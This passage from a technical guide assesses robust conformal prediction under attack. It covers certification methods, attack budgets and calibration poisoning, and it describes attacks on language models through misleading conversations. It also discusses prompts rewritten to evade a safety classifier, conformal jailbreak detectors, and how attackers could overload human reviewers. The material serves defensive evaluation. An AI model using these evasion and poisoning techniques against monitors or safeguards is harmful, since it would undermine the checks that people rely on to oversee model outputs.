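| | Verifier | Lipschitz-bounded network | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Weights and architecture | Control over training | Outputs only |
| Norms | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Mainly ℓ1 and ℓ2 |
| Same set every time for the same input | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Cost per image | Up to seconds, at test or calibration time | One run | One run to thousands |
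| Largest image model tested | Six layers | Convolutional network for ImageNet | Vision transformer for ImageNet |

Jeary and colleagues write that smoothing supports only the ℓ2 norm, while Massena and colleagues list it as supporting ℓ1 and ℓ∞ too. Any ℓ2 guarantee, whether from noise or from a Lipschitz constant, also covers an ℓ1 budget of the same radius, because a change's ℓ1 length is never smaller than its ℓ2 length. The ℓ∞ budget it covers is much smaller. On a CIFAR image, an ℓ2 budget of 0.03 covers an ℓ∞ budget of only about 0.0005.

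A deployer who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs has to use noise. Most large pretrained models also require noise. The Lipschitz approach doesn't work for those based on transformers, because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Noise is also the better choice for ℓ2 budgets of 0.1 or more, where it has produced useful sets and the other two methods have no comparable results.

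A verifier suits a small network with few inputs, such as a controller that reads a handful of sensors. This is especially true when the budget limits each sensor's error separately, because the verifier can handle such an ℓ∞ budget without conversion.

A Lipschitz-bounded network is a good choice when the deployer can train the model, expects only small ℓ2 changes and needs fast, repeatable answers. Its guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the whole system, including its weights and threshold. A noise-based predictor loses that protection if the attacker learns the noise in advance, so a deployer who can't keep the random numbers secret is better off accepting the Lipschitz-bounded network's larger sets.

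## What a claim of robust coverage does and does not promise

A typical claim of robust coverage is "90% coverage for every ℓ2 change of up to 0.25". Even if the proof is sound, a deployer has to check that the attackers, inputs and calibration data in the application match those in the proof.

A method described as "robust" may not resist attacks. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) uses the word for a method that combines several language models' ratings of the same text, so that the result depends less on any one model. Its guarantee is the ordinary one for exchangeable data and does not cover text altered to mislead the models.

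### Is the budget realistic?

A guarantee for one ball does not extend to changes outside it. For example, a sticker covering 4 by 4 pixels of a CIFAR image changes 48 color values. If each changes by half the brightness range, the change has an ℓ2 length of about 3.5, while the largest ℓ2 budget in the CIFAR-10 comparisons of CAS and BinCP was 0.75.

Some methods can prove a lower level of coverage beyond the stated radius. If RCP1 is calibrated to guarantee 90% coverage at r/σ = 0.5, the same formula guarantees 78% at twice that radius and 61% at three times, with σ fixed. A deployer who is unsure of the attacker's strength should ask for the guaranteed coverage at a range of radii.

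In *Provably Efficient and Robust Conformal Prediction under a Realistic Threat Model*, Carlevaro, Oneto and colleagues (2025) make the opposite objection, that the ball contains too many alterations. Finding the worst one is NP-hard in general, so a worst-case guarantee also covers alterations that no practical attack would find, which makes the prediction sets larger. They call some of these security claims unfalsifiable. In their threat model, the attacker knows everything about the classifier but can use only attacks from a list of known ones.

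Like the per-image version of Luo and colleagues' defence, this method calibrates on the most damaging listed attack for each image. It defines the most damaging attack as the one that leaves the true label with the lowest probability.

The proof works for the score 1 − p but not for APS, although the paper claims it works for both. Suppose an attack lowers the probability of cat from 0.70 to 0.55 and cat stays the top label. The paper's APS score includes the label's full probability, so cat's score also falls from 0.70 to 0.55. The version of the input with the lowest probability for a label therefore doesn't always have the highest score. A deployer who uses APS should keep the version with the highest score instead.

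With an ℓ2 budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, the method had 90% coverage and 1.7 labels per set, compared with 4.5 for VRCP. Other results in the same comparison are hard to accept. On CIFAR-100, for example, the method's sets averaged 4.2 labels, compared with 7.8 for standard conformal prediction. Attacked calibration images can only raise the threshold, so with the same model, score and test images, the method's sets should have been at least as large as the standard ones.

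A second experiment shows how much depends on the list. It used models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. These are the average set sizes for the most robust models:

| Attacks on the list | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| FGSM | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| PGD | 6.3 | 9.8 |
| BIM | 6.9 | 13.9 |
| All four | 7.1 | 15.4 |

DeepFool looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the model's answer. BIM, which repeats the FGSM step many times, is almost the same algorithm as PGD, yet it led to prediction sets 40% larger on CIFAR-100. A deployer who had listed only PGD would probably have missed the coverage target under BIM.

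A single attack that pushes coverage below 90% within the ball would refute a worst-case claim, so the charge of unfalsifiability is too strong. It is much harder to find out how much of the extra set size was necessary. Carlevaro and colleagues point out that a deployer can add a new attack to the list without retraining the model, but they acknowledge that their method offers no protection until somebody discovers the attack.

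### Who chooses the inputs, and who gets less than 90%?

Proofs of robust coverage assume that the attacker can alter an input but not choose which input to alter. The clean input must still be exchangeable with the calibration data, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* states this assumption explicitly for its own guarantee. In the earlier example of day and night photographs, an attacker who submits only night ones reduces coverage from 90% to 82% without changing any pixels. An attacker who finds one photograph on which the predictor fails can submit it repeatedly. If such failures make up a fifth of all traffic, coverage over all traffic can be as low as 72%.

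The overall 90% coverage guarantee still holds if an attacker chooses which ordinary inputs to alter, because worst-case coverage already counts every input the attacker could break as a miss. But the misses may all fall on the inputs the attacker cares about.

An attacker needs little information to pick vulnerable questions. When Hu and Su's attack targeted the 10% of questions on which the model was least confident, coverage on those questions fell by 40 percentage points, compared with 14 for a random 10%. Coverage fell by 38 points when attackers saw only the prediction sets and chose the questions with the largest ones, and by 36 when they ranked the questions with a separate model.

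By the same arithmetic, a guarantee of 90% coverage overall allows coverage as low as 1 − 0.1/g for a group of people who supply a share g of all inputs. This minimum is 80% for a group that supplies half of all inputs, 50% for one that supplies a fifth, and zero for one that supplies a tenth or less.

Hu and Su found a milder case in the language model Gemma-9B. Under attack, its overall coverage stayed at the 90% target, but coverage fell to 71% on the tenth of questions where the model's confidence was just high enough for coverage. Coverage can also fall below the target for some groups without an attack. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) reports that standard conformal methods do not reach the target in every category when prompts are of mixed types.

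A deployer can calibrate a separate threshold for each group, using the same worst-case bounds. Each group then needs enough calibration points, and the attacker must not be able to change an input's group.

### What can an attacker do without breaking coverage?

Robust coverage does not rule out attacks that enlarge the prediction set, such as OPSA from *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*. The harm depends on how the system handles large sets. Hu and Su studied a system that acts on its own when the set contains a single answer and otherwise asks a person. Without an attack, it acted alone on 45% of questions. Recalibrating it on attacked data brought coverage back to 90%, but it then acted alone on only 3.6%. It referred the rest to people, so an attacker could use this to overload the human reviewers.

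Single-label sets should be tested separately, because users trust them most. A wrong single label counts as a miss, so robust coverage of 90% limits such errors to 10% of all inputs. But if only 20% of inputs get a single-label set, half of those sets could be wrong.

Hu and Su examined the questions where the attack changed the system's top answer from right to wrong. Before recalibration, the prediction set for 12% of these questions contained only the wrong answer, so the system acted on it without asking anyone. For Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model, the figure was 71%.

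### Is the calibration data safe?

Methods that protect test inputs usually assume clean calibration data. In the running example, the threshold is the 18th smallest of 19 calibration scores. Suppose an attacker replaces the true label of the calibration image that scored 0.80 with the model's top choice, which scores 0.30. The threshold drops from 0.65 to 0.57, and coverage falls from 90% to 85%. Also doing this to the image that scored 0.65 lowers coverage to 80%.

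The attacker can also raise the threshold. If the attacker mislabels two clear photographs of cats as foxes, each gets a score of about 0.95, which becomes the threshold. The prediction set for the cat image from the running example then contains all three labels.

Zargarbashi and colleagues tested the first kind of attack on CIFAR-10. Changing one calibration label reduced standard coverage from 89.7% to 87.2%, and changing two reduced it to 85.9%. These losses are larger than expected, because one changed label moves the threshold by at most one rank. That should lower coverage by at most 1/(n+1), which is no more than a percentage point with the 100 to 150 calibration images they describe. The calibration sets in this test were probably smaller. With 1,000 calibration points, one false label would lower coverage by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

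The defence assumes that at most k labels are false. It computes the threshold for every way of changing up to k labels and takes the highest. The true labels are among these possibilities, so this threshold is at least as high as the one the true labels would give. Coverage on the poisoned data was 90.0% for one false label and 90.1% for two. With clean calibration data, the average set grew from 1.41 labels to 1.58 and 1.62, respectively.

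The same approach works when an attacker alters calibration images by a bounded amount. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 and the correction for sampling error, the prediction sets averaged 1.8 labels when the attacker could alter three images and 7.3 when the attacker could alter all of them. Protection against this poisoning changes only the threshold, so a deployer can combine it with test-time bounds on the scores.

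Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot add or delete calibration points. Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Split Conformal Interval Length Under Huber Contamination*, let a share δ of the data come from an arbitrary other source. With a 90% target, large samples and δ = 5%, their limits on the threshold correspond to coverage of clean data between 89.5% and 94.7%. An attacker who instead changed the highest-scoring 5% of points would lower coverage to 85%. Once the share of bad points reaches 10%, the threshold can rise without limit, and the sets or intervals become useless.

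Poisoned training data can't reduce average coverage on clean inputs, because the calibration step works for any model. The poisoning can still change individual prediction sets. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* introduces attacks that change the uncertainty reported for chosen examples instead of causing misclassifications.

Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, protect both kinds of data by splitting them.

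1. Divide the training data into separate parts, using a fixed rule based on each input, such as the sum of its pixel values.
2. Train one classifier on each part, and score a label by how many classifiers vote for it.
3. Divide the calibration data in the same way, and compute a threshold and a prediction set from each part.
4. Include a label in the final set if enough of these sets contain it.

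A single false label in the training data can affect only one classifier, and a single false label in the calibration data can affect only one threshold. Altering an input can affect two parts of the data, because it counts as deleting one point and inserting another.

With five calibration parts and a 90% target, a label needs four votes to be in the final set. A label in all five sets therefore stays in the final set after any change to a single part, while a label with exactly four votes might drop out.

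Scholten and Günnemann call a set "coverage reliable" if the attacker can't remove a label from it and "size reliable" if the attacker can't add one. Unlike robust coverage, these guarantees hold for the individual input. The drawback is that each classifier is trained on less data.

The rule for the number of votes treats the votes as independent, but all five sets are built for the same test input. If the true label's score is unusually high, several sets are likely to exclude it together. With 19 calibration points in each part and no ties, coverage on clean data would be about 87%, not 90%. With 1,000 points in each part, the shortfall is only about half a percentage point.

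EnCP, a 2026 method by Yang and colleagues, also partitions the data and takes a vote. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a defence against a limited number of poisoned training or calibration samples.

### Does the guarantee carry over to text?

An ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball describes small changes to numbers, so researchers who want a budget for text usually count edits instead. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* takes this approach with a language model that sorts news items into four topics. A smoothing-based certificate proved that the predicted topic would stay the same for 89% of items after one token was inserted, but for only 15% after five. An attacker can reword a prompt completely without changing its meaning, and rewording even one sentence can easily take more than five edits.

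Few published studies have tested conformal prediction on attacked language models. Hu and Su's false conversations are the clearest case of lost coverage, and two common repairs fail against them. Reweighting the calibration data does nothing, because the questions are the same with and without the attack, so every weight is 1. Giving each model its own threshold left three of the four main models at 61%, 72% and 74% coverage, against a target of 90%. In a wider test with six models and seven types of task, average coverage was 70%.

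A simple stress test can still help a deployer choose a model. Hu and Su measured how often each model abandoned its answer when the other speakers all gave the same wrong one. Models that abandoned their answers more often generally had lower coverage under attack, with rank correlations of −0.89 and −0.71 in two sets of experiments. The models' confidence and accuracy when answering alone were poor predictors of this coverage.

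*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a monitor that classifies prompts by safety risk. The underlying classifier was 59% accurate on 6,404 prompts rewritten to evade a safeguard, compared with 79% on ordinary prompts. The monitor's coverage still stayed above its theoretical bound, but at a higher cost. The rewritten prompts came from a fixed collection, so the test doesn't show how the monitor would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

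Two other papers from late 2026, *Conf-Guard* and *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, use conformal methods to detect jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. Detecting an attack is a different task from keeping the true answer in a prediction set under attack.

### Is the price worth paying?

Worst-case guarantees require more computation as well as larger prediction sets. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, from November 2026, proposes replacing most of that computation with a proxy certificate, a test that needs little computation but is sometimes wrong. The paper concerns a classifier's top label. The full certificate uses about 2,000 noisy copies of an input to check whether any change within the budget could alter that label.

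1. Run the expensive certificate on a few hundred clean inputs, which don't need labels.
2. Add noise to each of these inputs once and record the model's confidence in its prediction.
3. Find the lowest confidence cut-off at which the proxy would rarely approve an input that the certificate had refused.
4. For a new input, add noise once and approve the prediction if the confidence is above the cut-off.

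How low the calibrated rate of false approvals must be depends on the attack budget. To keep false approvals at or below 5% under attack, with r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the calibrated rate must be at most Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.28 ), or 2.7%. RCP1 sets its stricter target in the same way.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the results for this budget were:

| Method | Predictions approved | Network runs per image |
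|---|---|---|
| Expensive certificate | 70% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56% | 51 |
| Proxy first, certificate if it refuses | 72% | 829 |

The proxy outputs the label in 50 of its 51 runs. The combination accepts slightly more than the certificate alone because it includes some of the proxy's mistakes.

The proxy performs worse relative to the certificate as the budget grows. At r = 0.50 it approved 29% of predictions, compared with 55% for the certificate. At r = 0.75 the calibrated rate would have to be below 0.1%, which takes at least 1,200 calibration inputs, but the experiments used only 200 to 500. A version with much heavier calibration worked at this budget with a vision transformer, approving 39% of predictions, compared with 60% for the certificate.

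The weaker guarantee is that at most 5% of all inputs, on average, are both approved and successfully attacked. The error can be higher as a share of approved inputs. If the proxy approves 56% of inputs, up to 9% of those approvals could be wrong. In the news test with five insertions, the proxy approved only 4.5% of items. The measured risk was 3.3% of all items, which is within the 5% limit, but as many as three in four approvals may have been unsafe.

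The paper recommends the proxy where a bounded rate of mistakes is tolerable, as in large audits or in a service that uses the proxy to decide when to run the full certificate. Most inputs are not attacked, so running a model 2,000 times on each one, as the certificate requires, is wasteful. The full certificate is easiest to justify when one successful attack does serious harm, because an attacker can look for inputs on which the proxy is wrong, whereas the certificate proves that the particular input is safe, apart from a small sampling error.

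Robust coverage is closer to the proxy's guarantee than to the certificate's. It accounts for the worst alteration of each input, but it is an average over inputs, so the prediction sets for up to 10% of them may miss the true label. Worst-case bounds therefore protect against unknown attack algorithms but don't guarantee that any single prediction set is correct.

### Checklist

| Question about the claim | What to ask for |
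|---|---|
| What does "robust" refer to? | A definition that covers every alteration within a stated norm and radius, or a full list of attacks |
| Can a real attacker exceed the budget? | Examples of plausible attacks with their size in the same norm, and guaranteed coverage at larger budgets |
| Who selects the inputs? | Evidence that clean inputs resemble the calibration data, and a limit on repeated submissions |
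| Who gets less than the average? | Coverage under attack for each important group |
| What happens to the sets under attack? | Set sizes, and the error rate among single-label sets |
| Who could have changed the calibration data? | The source of the labels, and the number of false ones that the threshold can tolerate |
| Are the inputs text? | Tests with rewording and misleading context, not only with small edits |
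| Is the guarantee an average? | The error rate among the predictions that users will act on |
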